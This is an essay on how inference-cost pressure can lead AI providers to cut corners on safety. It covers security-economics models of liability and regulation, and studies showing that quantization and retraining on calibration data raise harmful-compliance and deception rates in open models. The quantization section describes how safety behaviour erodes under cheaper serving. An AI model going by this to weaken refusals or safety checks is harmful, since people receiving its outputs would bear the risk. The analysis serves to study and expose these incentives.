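# Inference cost pressure and the economics of cutting corners on AI safety

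## How hidden quality and harm to others lead firms to underspend on safety

Inference is running a trained AI model to answer a request. A company pays to train a model once, but inference costs money with every request because each answer ties up expensive chips. The provider, the company that runs the model and offers access to it, can lower that cost in several ways that customers rarely see. Some of these savings do no harm, but others may make a model more likely to help with a crime or give dangerous advice to someone who is ill.

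Security economics, a field that took shape around 2001, helps explain why a firm might accept a saving that does more damage than it is worth. Early work in the field examined why companies shipped software with holes they could have closed. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives explain insecurity at least as well as technical failings do. He argued that problems arise wherever the party that can protect a system is not the one that suffers when the protection fails. A provider that serves a cheaper version of its model is often in that position, and so is a downstream firm (a business that builds its own product on a provider's model).

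### Tokens, prices and ways of saving

Providers bill by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, puts a token at about three quarters of a word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable, a top model of the American company Anthropic, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Among Chinese developers, Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, Z.AI charged $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek charged about 87 cents for V4-Pro. Prices also vary widely within a single company. 赵 (Zhao), in *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出* (2026), a Chinese report on research by the bank UBS, lists Anthropic's output prices per million tokens as $5 for the small Haiku model, $25 for Opus and $50 for Fable.

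A thousand-token answer therefore sells for five cents at the top of this range and less than a tenth of a cent at the bottom. Saving a fifth of a cent per answer adds up to a significant sum only over millions of requests.

Software customers send requests to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider offers a named model. The name refers to a served configuration, which consists of the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the precision with which the provider stores them, the reasoning setting, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) and the safety checks around the model. The provider can switch to cheaper versions of nearly all of these without changing the name.

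- *Quantization* stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, so that it needs less memory and runs more cheaply.
- *Distillation* trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, and the student then does the work at lower cost.
- *Routing* chooses automatically which of several models answers a request, which lets easy questions go to a cheap one.
- A *fallback model*, often a cheaper one, takes over when the first choice is rationed, unavailable, retired or withheld for safety reasons.
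- *Lower reasoning effort* means that the model works through a problem at less length before it answers, and so uses fewer tokens.
- *Lighter safety checks* save on safety classifiers, the separate models or small add-ons that look for dangerous content in requests and answers, by making them smaller or running them less often.

Customers openly use some of these methods themselves. Cursor, which makes coding tools, put the cost of building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, and at $1,339 when it split the work between its own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. This involved no deception, because the buyer chose the cheaper arrangement and could inspect the browser.

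### The squeeze in the second half of 2026

*AI交易裂缝扩大* (许 [Xu], 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, by up to 80% in late July. An index of what customers actually pay for Anthropic's tokens fell from above $1.70 in mid-September to $0.83 about five weeks later. The matching index for OpenAI was at $0.45.

Spending data from Ramp, a corporate card company, show the same decline among American businesses. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) uses these data to report that the effective price firms pay per token fell 41% between March and September. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist, reports a further drop of 21% in a single month. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) notes that no token price captures all activity. These averages can also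 fall because customers switch to cheaper models, even if list prices don't change.

About 60% of the companies in the UBS research had put some limit on their AI spending, usually by sending simple tasks to cheaper models. Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reported a survey in which 89% of organizations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans because of token costs, though the survey came from Cloudera, a software vendor, and should be read with caution. In Ramp's data, however, the most expensive models of OpenAI and Anthropic took 69.5% of spending in October, up slightly from 67.7% in September. But Kharazian also found that customer service and support teams' share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and he thinks their work is a good candidate for cheaper and faster models. In this work, the model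 talks to members of the public who did not choose it.

Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell over the year while rents rose for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Providers therefore earned less per token while paying more for hardware. He attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

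Anthropic's third-quarter accounts show this pressure on one provider. Revenue rose to $17 billion from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, but operating expenses rose faster, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company mainly blamed computing capacity bought under short-term commitments, which it said costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters.

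Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and about $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation scheme, fell from 19% to 15%. It is a better measure of the cost pressure than the quarter's loss, because Anthropic would have reported a profit without the donation charges. The research firm Sacra puts compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter at $9.86 billion and attributes the thinner margin mainly to $5 billion of costlier short-term compute. Sacra also warns that the total includes spending beyond serving customers' requests, so it doesn't show what an answer costs to produce.

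All this is a motive for saving in general, not evidence that Anthropic or anyone else saved on safety. A company in this position can also sign longer contracts, which is the remedy Anthropic describes. It has committed to about $895 billion of spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure, and expects long-term capacity to replace expensive short-term capacity.

### Four ideas from security economics

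Ordinary software has high fixed costs and almost no cost per copy. Anderson used this to explain the well-known habit of shipping early and fixing problems later, since being first to market mattered more than having a sound product. With AI models, each request also costs money, and a provider can cut that cost at any time after release, even after outside testers have finished their work. The reasons it might cut too far are the same as for ordinary software.

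An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects the machine from viruses, but hardly $1 to stop it from being used in an attack on Amazon or Microsoft. Even a well-informed owner has little reason to pay, because the damage falls on someone else. That damage can far exceed the private gain. In *Security Economics*, a later history of the field, Anderson (2012) described a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its operators around $3.5 million, and he and his colleagues estimated that each dollar earned cost other people $100. Similarly, if a cheaply served model helps a fraudster write convincing letters, the harm falls on victims who bought nothing from the provider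 and have no contract with it.

Information is asymmetric when one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other cannot check. Anderson's 2001 paper contains a small example that fits AI services fairly well. A firm that sold authentication chips said some printer makers had built their laser printers to recognize a competitor's toner cartridge and quietly drop from 1200 dots per inch to 300. The maker knew the resolution, but the owner saw a somewhat worse page and could blame the cartridge, the paper or the file.

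Moral hazard is the temptation to cut effort or cost when the other party cannot observe it. It differs from asymmetric information in that it concerns what somebody does rather than what they know. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) gives the standard example of a policyholder who grows reckless because the insurer cannot watch, and adds one from computer networks, where a router can silently drop some of the packets it has agreed to carry. Economists first became interested in information security through the case of British banks, which grew careless about card fraud while their customers bore the losses. An AI provider that switches to a lower precision when demand is high is acting like the router that drops packets if the customer is paying for something better.

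A market for lemons can result when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Anderson retold the economist George Akerlof's argument with 100 good used cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car sells at that price, buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, and the price drops to $1,000. More generally, if buyers believe that a share q of the cars is good, they offer $1,000 + $2,000·q. That is less than $3,000 unless q is 1, so owners of good cars still won't sell.

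This deliberately extreme example assumes that no buyer values a good car more than its owner does, that each car is sold only once, and that no seller has a reputation to lose. Akerlof expected guarantees, brand names and certification to develop in response to the problem, though certifiers paid by the seller have incentives of their own. AI customers come back every day, and a software company that sends thousands of coding tasks to a model will probably notice if the code gets worse, so general quality is partly visible. Safety is much less visible, because weaker refusals become apparent only when someone asks for something harmful, and that person has no reason to complain when the model complies. A provider with a reputation to protect therefore has more reason to maintain its coding scores than its refusals.

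A seller may make its cheap version poor to push customers toward a more expensive one, rather than to save money. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who explained in 1849 why railways ran third-class carriages with no roof. A roof would have cost only a few thousand francs, but the companies left it off so that passengers who could afford second class would not travel third. An AI provider may likewise keep its free service weak to sell subscriptions, and from outside this looks the same as cost-cutting.

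### When the seller does not know either

The argument from lemons needs a seller who knows the truth. Ian Grigg, who worked on financial cryptography, thought that security had no such seller. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, compared a burglar alarm with a gate. Anyone can kick a gate to see whether it holds. The owner of an alarm can check that it beeps, but not that it prevents burglaries, and hiring a burglar to try it would show only what that one burglar could do. The shop that sold the alarm is no wiser. On his blog two years earlier, Financial Cryptography (2006), he had sorted markets by who knows the quality of the goods:

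| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller knows | Efficient goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| Seller does not know | "Limes" (insurance) | "Silver bullets" (security) |

Grigg argued that people in the bottom right corner copy one another and settle on "best practices" that protect them from blame, whether or not these stop attacks.

In Financial Cryptography's *Proving that you know something about security* (2008), Grigg took up an anonymous reader's objection that people who make security software full-time surely know more about it than most buyers do. Whether sellers do know more was never properly tested. In Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), he discussed a survey in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The survey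 showed that buyers were ignorant, which everyone already accepted. Grigg admitted that he had only anecdotes to show that sellers were ignorant too, and he suggested asking sellers how good their products are and comparing their answers with the rate of incidents. Anderson and Moore had already conceded in 2006 that in many cases "even the vendor does not know how secure its software is."

A provider that quantizes a model and never repeats its safety tests on the cheaper version knows what it changed and exactly how much money it saved. It does not know whether the change raised the harmful-compliance rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model carries out instead of refusing. Grigg is right about this provider, which has no test result to hide. A law that made it publish everything it knew about the new version's safety would therefore reveal nothing about it.

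Moral hazard still applies despite this objection, because the provider knows when it has cut corners or skipped testing, and the customer cannot see either decision. The provider can also find out what it doesn't know more easily than the alarm seller can. It owns both versions of the model, so it can send the same few thousand harmful requests to each and count the refusals. This test would miss new kinds of attack, which was Grigg's point about burglars, but it would catch a large drop in refusals. A provider in this position is therefore largely ignorant by choice, which raises the question of when that choice is profitable.

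### When a cut pays the provider and costs everyone else more

Suppose that a cut saves an amount s on each request. It raises the chance that the request leads to harm by Δp, and the harm, when it happens, costs H, whoever bears it. Society as a whole loses from the cut if

Δp·H > s.

The provider does a different sum. Of any harm it pays only a fraction λ, through damages, refunds or repairs; λ is the provider's share of harm. It also runs a risk π that customers notice the cut, in which case it loses profit L, counted per request like everything else. The cut pays the provider if

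s > λ·Δp·H + π·L.

An externality appears in these formulas as a low λ, and asymmetric information as a low π. Moral hazard is worst when both are low. Gordon and Loeb's well-known model of security investment calculates how much a firm should spend to protect against its own losses. The formulas above also leave out pressure from competition. If rivals make the same cut and lower their prices, a provider that doesn't will lose customers who cannot see what they would be paying extra for.

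Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cut saves $0.002 per request, raises the chance of a $50,000 harm by 1 in 10 million, and has no chance of being noticed by customers (π = 0). The cut then adds $0.005 of expected harm per request, two and a half times the saving, so it is wasteful. The provider still profits from it whenever λ·$0.005 is less than $0.002, or λ is below 0.4. The table shows the calculation for a provider that bears a tenth of the harm.

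| Invented example, λ = 0.1 and π = 0 | Per request | Per billion requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving | $0.002 | $2 million |
| Expected harm to everyone | $0.005 | $5 million |
| Harm that the provider pays for | $0.0005 | $0.5 million |
| Provider's gain | $0.0015 | $1.5 million |
| Net loss to society | $0.003 | $3 million |

Across a billion requests, the cut causes about a hundred additional harms. The provider gains a net $1.5 million, and other people bear $4.5 million in losses.

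Even a small chance of discovery can deter a provider from cutting safety. If it would lose $150 million of profit, or $0.15 per request, when customers noticed the cut, a 1% chance of their noticing would cancel the whole gain. This may be why providers worry about visible drops in quality even where no court would hold them liable. But the risk of discovery deters a provider only if its customers care about the cut. Where the harm falls on strangers, customers may learn of the cut and be content with the lower price. The loss from discovery, L, is then close to zero, however high the chance of discovery, π.

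The same arithmetic explains why a provider might never test. With the saving and the harm as above, society is better off without the cut once Δp exceeds 0.4 in 10 million. A provider with λ = 0.1 that faces no penalty from its customers is better off without it only once Δp exceeds 4 in 10 million. If its engineers are confident that Δp is below 4 in 10 million, no test result could change the decision, so the company gains nothing by paying for the test, even though the result would matter a great deal to everyone else. The range of Δp in which a cut profits the provider but leaves society worse off widens as λ falls, and disappears at λ = 1.

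Δp is hard to measure, because no laboratory can observe an event that happens once in 10 million requests. Researchers can measure the harmful-compliance rate, but to get from that to Δp they must guess how many requests seek dangerous help and how many of the additional harmful answers lead to actual harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 request in 10,000 seeks dangerous help, that the cut raises compliance with such requests by one percentage point, and that one in ten of the additional answers leads to actual harm. Multiplying these gives the 1 in 10 million of the example. If the share of dangerous requests is really ten times higher, so is Δp, and a cut that looked harmless can turn out not to be worth making. The formulas also cover only safety. A duller or less accurate answer is worth less to the person who asked for it, and that loss has to be counted separately.

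Many cuts pass the social test. If the cut in the example raised the chance of harm by 1 in 100 million, the expected harm would be $0.0005 against a saving of $0.002. Refusing it would waste $0.0015 per request that could have gone into lower prices or better safety checks elsewhere. Some cuts may even reduce risk, since a smaller model may be less able to help with a dangerous task. But customer pressure can block efficient cuts too, because the provider's expected loss from customers leaving, π·L, does not depend on Δp, the added chance of harm. With L at $0.15 per request, a 2% chance that customers notice and leave costs the provider $0.003, which is more than the saving. The provider will then drop an efficient cut just as it would drop a dangerous one, unless its customers can tell them apart.

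## A market model of safety spending by one AI provider and its business customers

The decision rule for a single cut assumes the provider acts alone. But many AI products reach the public through a downstream firm, which can add its own safety measures and has to agree to the provider's price. Whether the two firms together spend enough on safety depends on who pays for accidents and what each firm can see. Economic models of this problem start from a simpler case, in which a single firm protects itself.

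### One firm protecting itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm that can spend a sum z to lower its chance of a security breach. Without that spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. The potential loss L is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so the firm expects to lose vL. Spending z brings the probability of success down from v to S(z, v), and the firm chooses the z that maximizes

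[v − S(z, v)]·L − z.

A firm should stop spending on protection when one more dollar removes only one more dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each dollar buys less protection than the one before. They studied two families of functions for the chance of a breach, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where v is the chance that an attack succeeds without protection, z is the spending, and α and β measure how productive the spending is. For both, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and it is often much lower. In one of their examples, which uses the first family, an attack is certain to succeed without protection, the potential loss L is $400,000, α is 0.00001 and β is 1. The firm should then spend $100,000, which halves the chance of a breach, and accept the remaining risk.

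Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every function with diminishing returns. Willemson showed that it doesn't in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by constructing functions that meet all their conditions but for which the best level of spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition, on the smoothness of the function, raises the figure to close to 100%. In these examples a finite sum removes the threat almost entirely, so it can be worth spending nearly the whole expected loss. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% rule to many other functions. Attackers who adapt also weaken the rule. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a defender facing a rational attacker may do best to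 spend as much as the entire potential loss.

For AI safety, who bears the loss L matters more than the exact percentage. Gordon and Loeb counted only the firm's own loss and named externalities as a subject for later work. Suppose the firm in their example bears a tenth of the $400,000 loss and other people bear the rest. The first dollar it spends on protection then saves it only 40 cents, so it spends nothing, although $100,000 would still be the best amount to spend for the firm and the others combined.

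### A provider and several competing customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, put a similar function into a market with one provider and at least two competing downstream firms. His running example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot may give unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about canceling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. Events in the model happen in this order:

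1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

The profits are

provider's profit = access fees − inference costs − provider's safety investment

firm's profit = sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − firm's safety investment.

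Accident costs, which include lost reputation and regulatory penalties, appear only in the firm's equation. The provider cares about safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

For each unit that a firm sells, production and accidents together cost

c = a + b/N^β.

N is the amount of safety data behind the firm's version of the model, a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the penalty for having too little data, and β is how quickly more data reduces that penalty. Tsoy took this form from scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more training data, but it is mathematically the same as Gordon and Loeb's first family. The firm collects k examples and the provider collects n, which together give N = k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples fit the firm's task less well than the firm's own. If ρ is 0.5,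 then 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's.

A firm that lowers its accident costs can sell more, and some of the additional sales come from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but only a transfer within the industry. Each firm therefore invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, much as competitors can overspend on advertising. For five firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), with β = 1, his formulas put their safety data 53% above the level that is best for industry profit. This is still about 3% below the level that is best for market welfare, which also includes what consumers gain from the products. With closer substitutes (0.8), the firms' safety data is about 9% above the level that is best for welfare. These comparisons do not yet include the harm that accidents do to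 consumers.

The provider has the opposite problem. It pays for safety training before it bargains with the firms, and each firm then hands over only part of what it gains from access. If the provider's bargaining power gives it half of each firm's gain, it weighs the full cost of another training example against half of the benefit. The firms would be better off jointly paying the provider to do more safety training, but they don't offer to because each one bargains separately.

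Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the gap. Five firms each want safety data worth 100 of their own examples, ρ is 0.5, the provider receives half of the gains through subscription fees, and an example costs a firm 40 times what it costs the provider.

| Provider's examples | Worth to each firm | Each firm adds | Total for each firm | Cost to the industry (one provider example = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
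| 2,500 (provider's own choice) | 50 | 50 | 100 | 12,500 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 10,400 |
| 10,000 (best for industry profit) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |

The provider collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The finished products are still just as safe, because the firms make up the shortfall, though at greater expense. Underspending by the provider reduces final safety only when the provider would otherwise have exceeded the level of safety the firms reach on their own. This is more likely in a market with many firms, because the same training benefits all of them. With enough firms, the provider does all the safety training.

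Inference costs affect safety investment only indirectly in this model. When they rise, the firms' costs rise and sales shrink, so preventing accidents is worth less and total safety investment falls. The price war of 2026 would not reduce safety investment in this way. Tsoy argues in an appendix that rival providers push fees down but do not change safety investment, provided that switching is costly enough for providers to keep earning something. This result depends on the order of events, because a provider in the model cannot undo its safety training after agreeing to a lower fee.

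### Minimum standards and liability

A regulator might set a minimum level of safety for the finished products. This changes nothing if the firms already exceed it. Otherwise, they add data to comply, and the provider invests at least as much as before. If the regulator instead set a minimum for the provider's own model, a rule that moved the provider from 2,500 examples to 6,400 in the table would leave the products exactly as safe and save the industry money. Only a requirement above 10,000 examples would make the products safer.

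If rules are so strict that compliance costs the provider more than it can recover in fees, it leaves the market, and firms facing too high a standard may stop using AI. Fines for accidents also increase safety investment, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption. A subsidy for the provider's safety training, funded partly by taxing the companies involved, could achieve what the separate negotiations fail to. Tsoy assumes throughout that audits work perfectly.

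Tsoy also let the provider bear some of the accident costs. In this version, the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's safety training as well as the access fee, so each knows what the other is getting. If the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same, and the fee rises to cover the provider's new risk. Additional liability encourages investment by making each preventable accident more expensive, but discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. Investment rises overall if training can prevent most of the accidents.

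The result means that a low provider's share of harm, λ, need not matter as long as the downstream firm bears the rest and can see what it is buying. In practice, though, injured people must first find a company that is legally liable and able to pay.

### A model in which weak rules backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion about minimum standards, which is that weak ones can backfire. In the simplest version of its model, one provider and one downstream firm first agree how to split the revenue. The provider then sets an initial level of safety, the firm raises it further, and revenue grows with the final level. Each party's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes. The table applies the paper's formulas with every cost and revenue parameter set to 1 and the revenue split equally.

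| Minimum standard | Provider's level | Final level | Provider's profit | Firm's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the firm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A standard of 0.49 can backfire even though the unregulated product already reaches 0.50, because it requires the firm to reach 0.49 whatever the provider does. The provider can then do nothing and still collect half of the revenue, while the firm does all the work for almost no profit. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with these quadratic costs, some standard slightly below the unregulated level backfires for any division of revenue that leaves both parties a share.

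Standards for both parties can have the opposite effect. In the last row, safety doubles and both profits rise by a third. Neither party would invest this much voluntarily, since each pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only half of the revenue it produces. Under a binding rule, each can count on the other to do its part, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

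Tsoy found no backfiring and attributes the difference to their stylized costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest two more specific reasons. First, without regulation, the firm in Laufer and colleagues' model adds a fixed amount to whatever the provider supplies, so a provider that does less ends up with a worse product and less revenue. A minimum standard removes that penalty. Tsoy's firms aim for a fixed total and make up any shortfall even without a rule, so a weak standard gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. Second, Laufer and colleagues' provider chooses its effort after the revenue split is settled, whereas Tsoy's provider chooses first and receives a lower fee if it leaves the firms more to do.

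Neither paper tests its model against data from real companies. Laufer and colleagues' timing is more realistic for a provider deciding how to serve a model it has already sold, because the price is usually settled before the provider decides how to answer any particular request.

### Harm to strangers and cuts that customers cannot see

Tsoy's downstream firms invest in safety because accidents cost them money. A travel agency that gives bad advice loses customers, but a firm whose writing tool helps a fraudster may lose nothing. Tsoy considered uncompensated harm to consumers in an appendix, and the same equations can describe harm to strangers if it rises with sales. Suppose that other people bear nine times as much of the preventable harm as the firms do. For the five firms with moderately close substitutes, the best level of safety data is then about three times what they choose, instead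 of 3% more. Their choice doesn't change, because the additional harm doesn't reduce anyone's profit. If training cannot prevent most of the harm, counting the harm to others can even lower the best level of training, because more safety training makes the product cheaper to supply, which increases sales and the accidents that remain.

Neither Tsoy's model nor Gordon and Loeb's covers catastrophes. Gordon and Loeb excluded them because a firm facing ruin no longer weighs a loss only by its probability. Tsoy considered only smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate with more training. Also, if a disaster would cost far more than a company owns, the amount the company expects to pay stops growing with the harm.

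The model's most important assumption for inference savings is that safety investment means spending on training data, a one-time expense that the provider cannot undo after the firms have signed. The model also treats the cost of inference as a separate, fixed amount per token. In practice, a provider can introduce quantization, shorter reasoning and lighter safety checks at any point during the contract, and these can lower the cost of inference while raising the cost of accidents.

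The hypothetical cut described earlier saves the provider $0.002 per request and adds $0.005 of expected harm. If the downstream firm bears the harm and can see the cut, it will want at least $0.005 off the fee. The provider saves only $0.002, so it won't make the cut, whichever of them is legally liable. If the firm can't see the cut, the provider keeps both the full fee and the saving, and the firm doesn't know it needs to add safety measures of its own. The division of liability then matters, because a provider that had to pay for more than 40% of the harm would not make the cut.

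When a cut in safety spending harms only people outside the deal, a firm that sees the cut can share the $0.002 saved with the provider. A contract that ties payment to measured results could protect the firm from a hidden cut, but neither company has a reason to write one that protects outsiders.

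## Running a model at lower numerical precision

Quantization is one of the simplest ways for a provider to lower the cost of inference after it has sold access to a model. A trained model usually stores each weight as a 16-bit number, and quantization rounds it to 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. Most of the model's answers look much the same as before.

### How rounding works

Quantization software handles weights in small groups, often 64 or 128 at a time. Suppose the smallest weight in a group is −0.60 and the largest is 0.90. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the software spaces 16 levels 0.10 apart across this range and records only which level is closest to each weight. Eight bits allow 256 levels, about 0.006 apart.

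| Original weight | Nearest 4-bit level | Error at 4 bits | Nearest 8-bit level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.600 |
| −0.23 | −0.20 | +0.03 | −0.229 |
| 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.041 |
| 0.37 | 0.40 | +0.03 | 0.371 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 |

The rounding error can reach 0.05 at 4 bits but only 0.003 at 8 bits. One outlier makes rounding coarser for its whole group. For example, if the largest weight were 2.40, the 4-bit levels would be 0.20 apart.

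The software must also store the position and spacing of each group's levels. With groups of 64 weights, this adds about half a bit per weight, so a 4-bit model really uses about 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 27 billion weights then needs about 15 gigabytes of memory instead of 54. At 8 bits it needs about 29. The provider can run the smaller version on fewer chips, or serve more customers at once on the same number of chips. Answers also arrive sooner, because the chip reads less data from memory for each token.

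INT8 and INT4 usually mean plain rounding to 8 and 4 bits. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) also stores 4-bit numbers, but it first runs sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find which weights receive large inputs. Errors in those weights do the most damage, so AWQ scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match. If it doubles the 0.04 in the table to 0.08, the nearest level is 0.10, which has the effect of 0.05 once the input is halved. The error shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01. GPTQ, another common method, uses calibration data to adjust the weights it has not yet rounded so that they offset earlier rounding errors.

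### What calibration data leaves out

Calibration protects the weights that matter most for processing the sample text. Developers choose that text to preserve capability, and it typically consists of code and ordinary chat. Such text contains few requests that a model would refuse, so calibration is unlikely to protect weights that matter mainly for refusing.

Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, put this argument into mathematical form. Suppose a model is about to refuse or comply. Let m be the margin by which it favors refusing, and σ the typical amount by which rounding shifts that margin. The chance that rounding flips the decision is then

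Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each bit removed roughly doubles σ. If the margin is three times σ at 4 bits, the decision flips about 0.1% of the time, and about 7% of the time at 3 bits. If the margin is only half of σ at 4 bits, it flips 31% of the time, though at 8 bits it would almost never flip. Poor coverage in the calibration data makes σ larger for the neglected behavior.

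If the argument is right, refusals of blatantly harmful requests will persist because training reinforces them heavily, and borderline decisions will change first. Ferrara considers the measurements consistent with this argument but not proof of it.

Methods for lowering a model's precision can make it less safe if they also retrain it on calibration data, even when that data is harmless. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied three such methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, using ten harmless conversations. The original model carried out 0.3% of harmful requests, compared with 16.9% to 42.3% for the 4-bit versions and 15.1% to 41.7% for the 8-bit versions. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights very little, so most of the loss of safety probably came from retraining on text without refusals rather than from the lower precision.

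### What 300 prompts can show

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, November 2026) compared four versions of Qwen3-4B, an open Chinese model with 4 billion weights. It used 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the answers. SORRY-Bench consists of harmful requests, and DeceptionBench measures how often a model goes along with deception. InFoBench and WildChat measure how well a model handles harmless instructions and ordinary user requests.

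The last column below gives the 95% sampling error for the difference between full precision and INT4. The formula is 1.96·√[p₁(1 − p₁)/300 + p₂(1 − p₂)/300], where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates.

| Rate (%) | Full precision | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 | INT4 change (points) | Sampling error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful compliance (SORRY-Bench) | 14.67 | 13.33 | 11.00 | 19.00 | +4.33 | ±6.0 |
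| Deception (DeceptionBench) | 42.67 | 47.00 | 45.33 | 53.67 | +11.00 | ±7.9 |
| Instructions followed (InFoBench) | 83.33 | 80.33 | 77.67 | 82.33 | −1.00 | ±6.0 |
| Ordinary requests handled (WildChat) | 66.00 | 62.67 | 62.33 | 57.67 | −8.33 | ±7.7 |

Only the INT4 changes in deception and in responses to ordinary requests exceed sampling error, so AWQ's apparent improvement in harmful compliance may be chance. The INT4 change on ordinary requests is a loss of general quality rather than safety.

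Even the deception result is less certain than it looks. With twelve comparisons, a strict correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below about 0.004, and this one is about 0.007. But if all versions answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt would be a more sensitive test. INT4 complied with 13 more harmful requests than full precision did, which would be statistically significant in that test if the judge's verdict changed on fewer than about 40 of the 300 prompts. Agnihotri and colleagues report only the totals, and they acknowledge that they did not repeat the tests with different random seeds or calculate confidence intervals.

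Other evidence suggests that the rise in harmful compliance is real. When Agnihotri and colleagues used a different judge on 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, compliance rose from 35.92% at full precision to 44.13% under INT4, an increase of 8.2 points with a sampling error of 6.6. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found a rise of 3.8 points on SORRY-Bench for a later version of Qwen3-4B, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.0. Changing the judge in the Agnihotri study also more than doubled the full-precision rate, so harmful-compliance rates from different judges are not comparable.

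The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to lose much more under INT4, with its harmful compliance rising from 56.67% to 77.56%. But its output also got much worse in general. Its score on a coding test fell from 41.46% to 9.15%, and the share of its SORRY-Bench answers that Agnihotri and colleagues classed as incoherent because they were so repetitive rose from 3.11% to 42%. For example, when asked for an insult, it kept repeating that it was not "insinuating" anyone.

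Since 77.56% and 42% add up to 119.56%, at least 19.56% of the answers must have been both incoherent and counted as compliance. Coherent compliance was therefore at most 58.0%. It was at least 53.6% at full precision, so it rose by no more than 4.4 points, compared with 20.9 in the headline figure. A repetitive answer can still contain something harmful, but if the judge counts babble as compliance, a broken model will be scored as dangerous.

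### Refusals in other models

Lowering precision doesn't always make a model more compliant. Kaya's 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 5.0 points fewer SORRY-Bench requests than the original, while the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B complied with 3.2 points more. In further tests with disguised harmful requests and other difficult prompts, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. The random errors raised compliance in some cases and lowered it in others, with an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the estimated effect. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors in each version, and a provider can't predict it from the number of bits.

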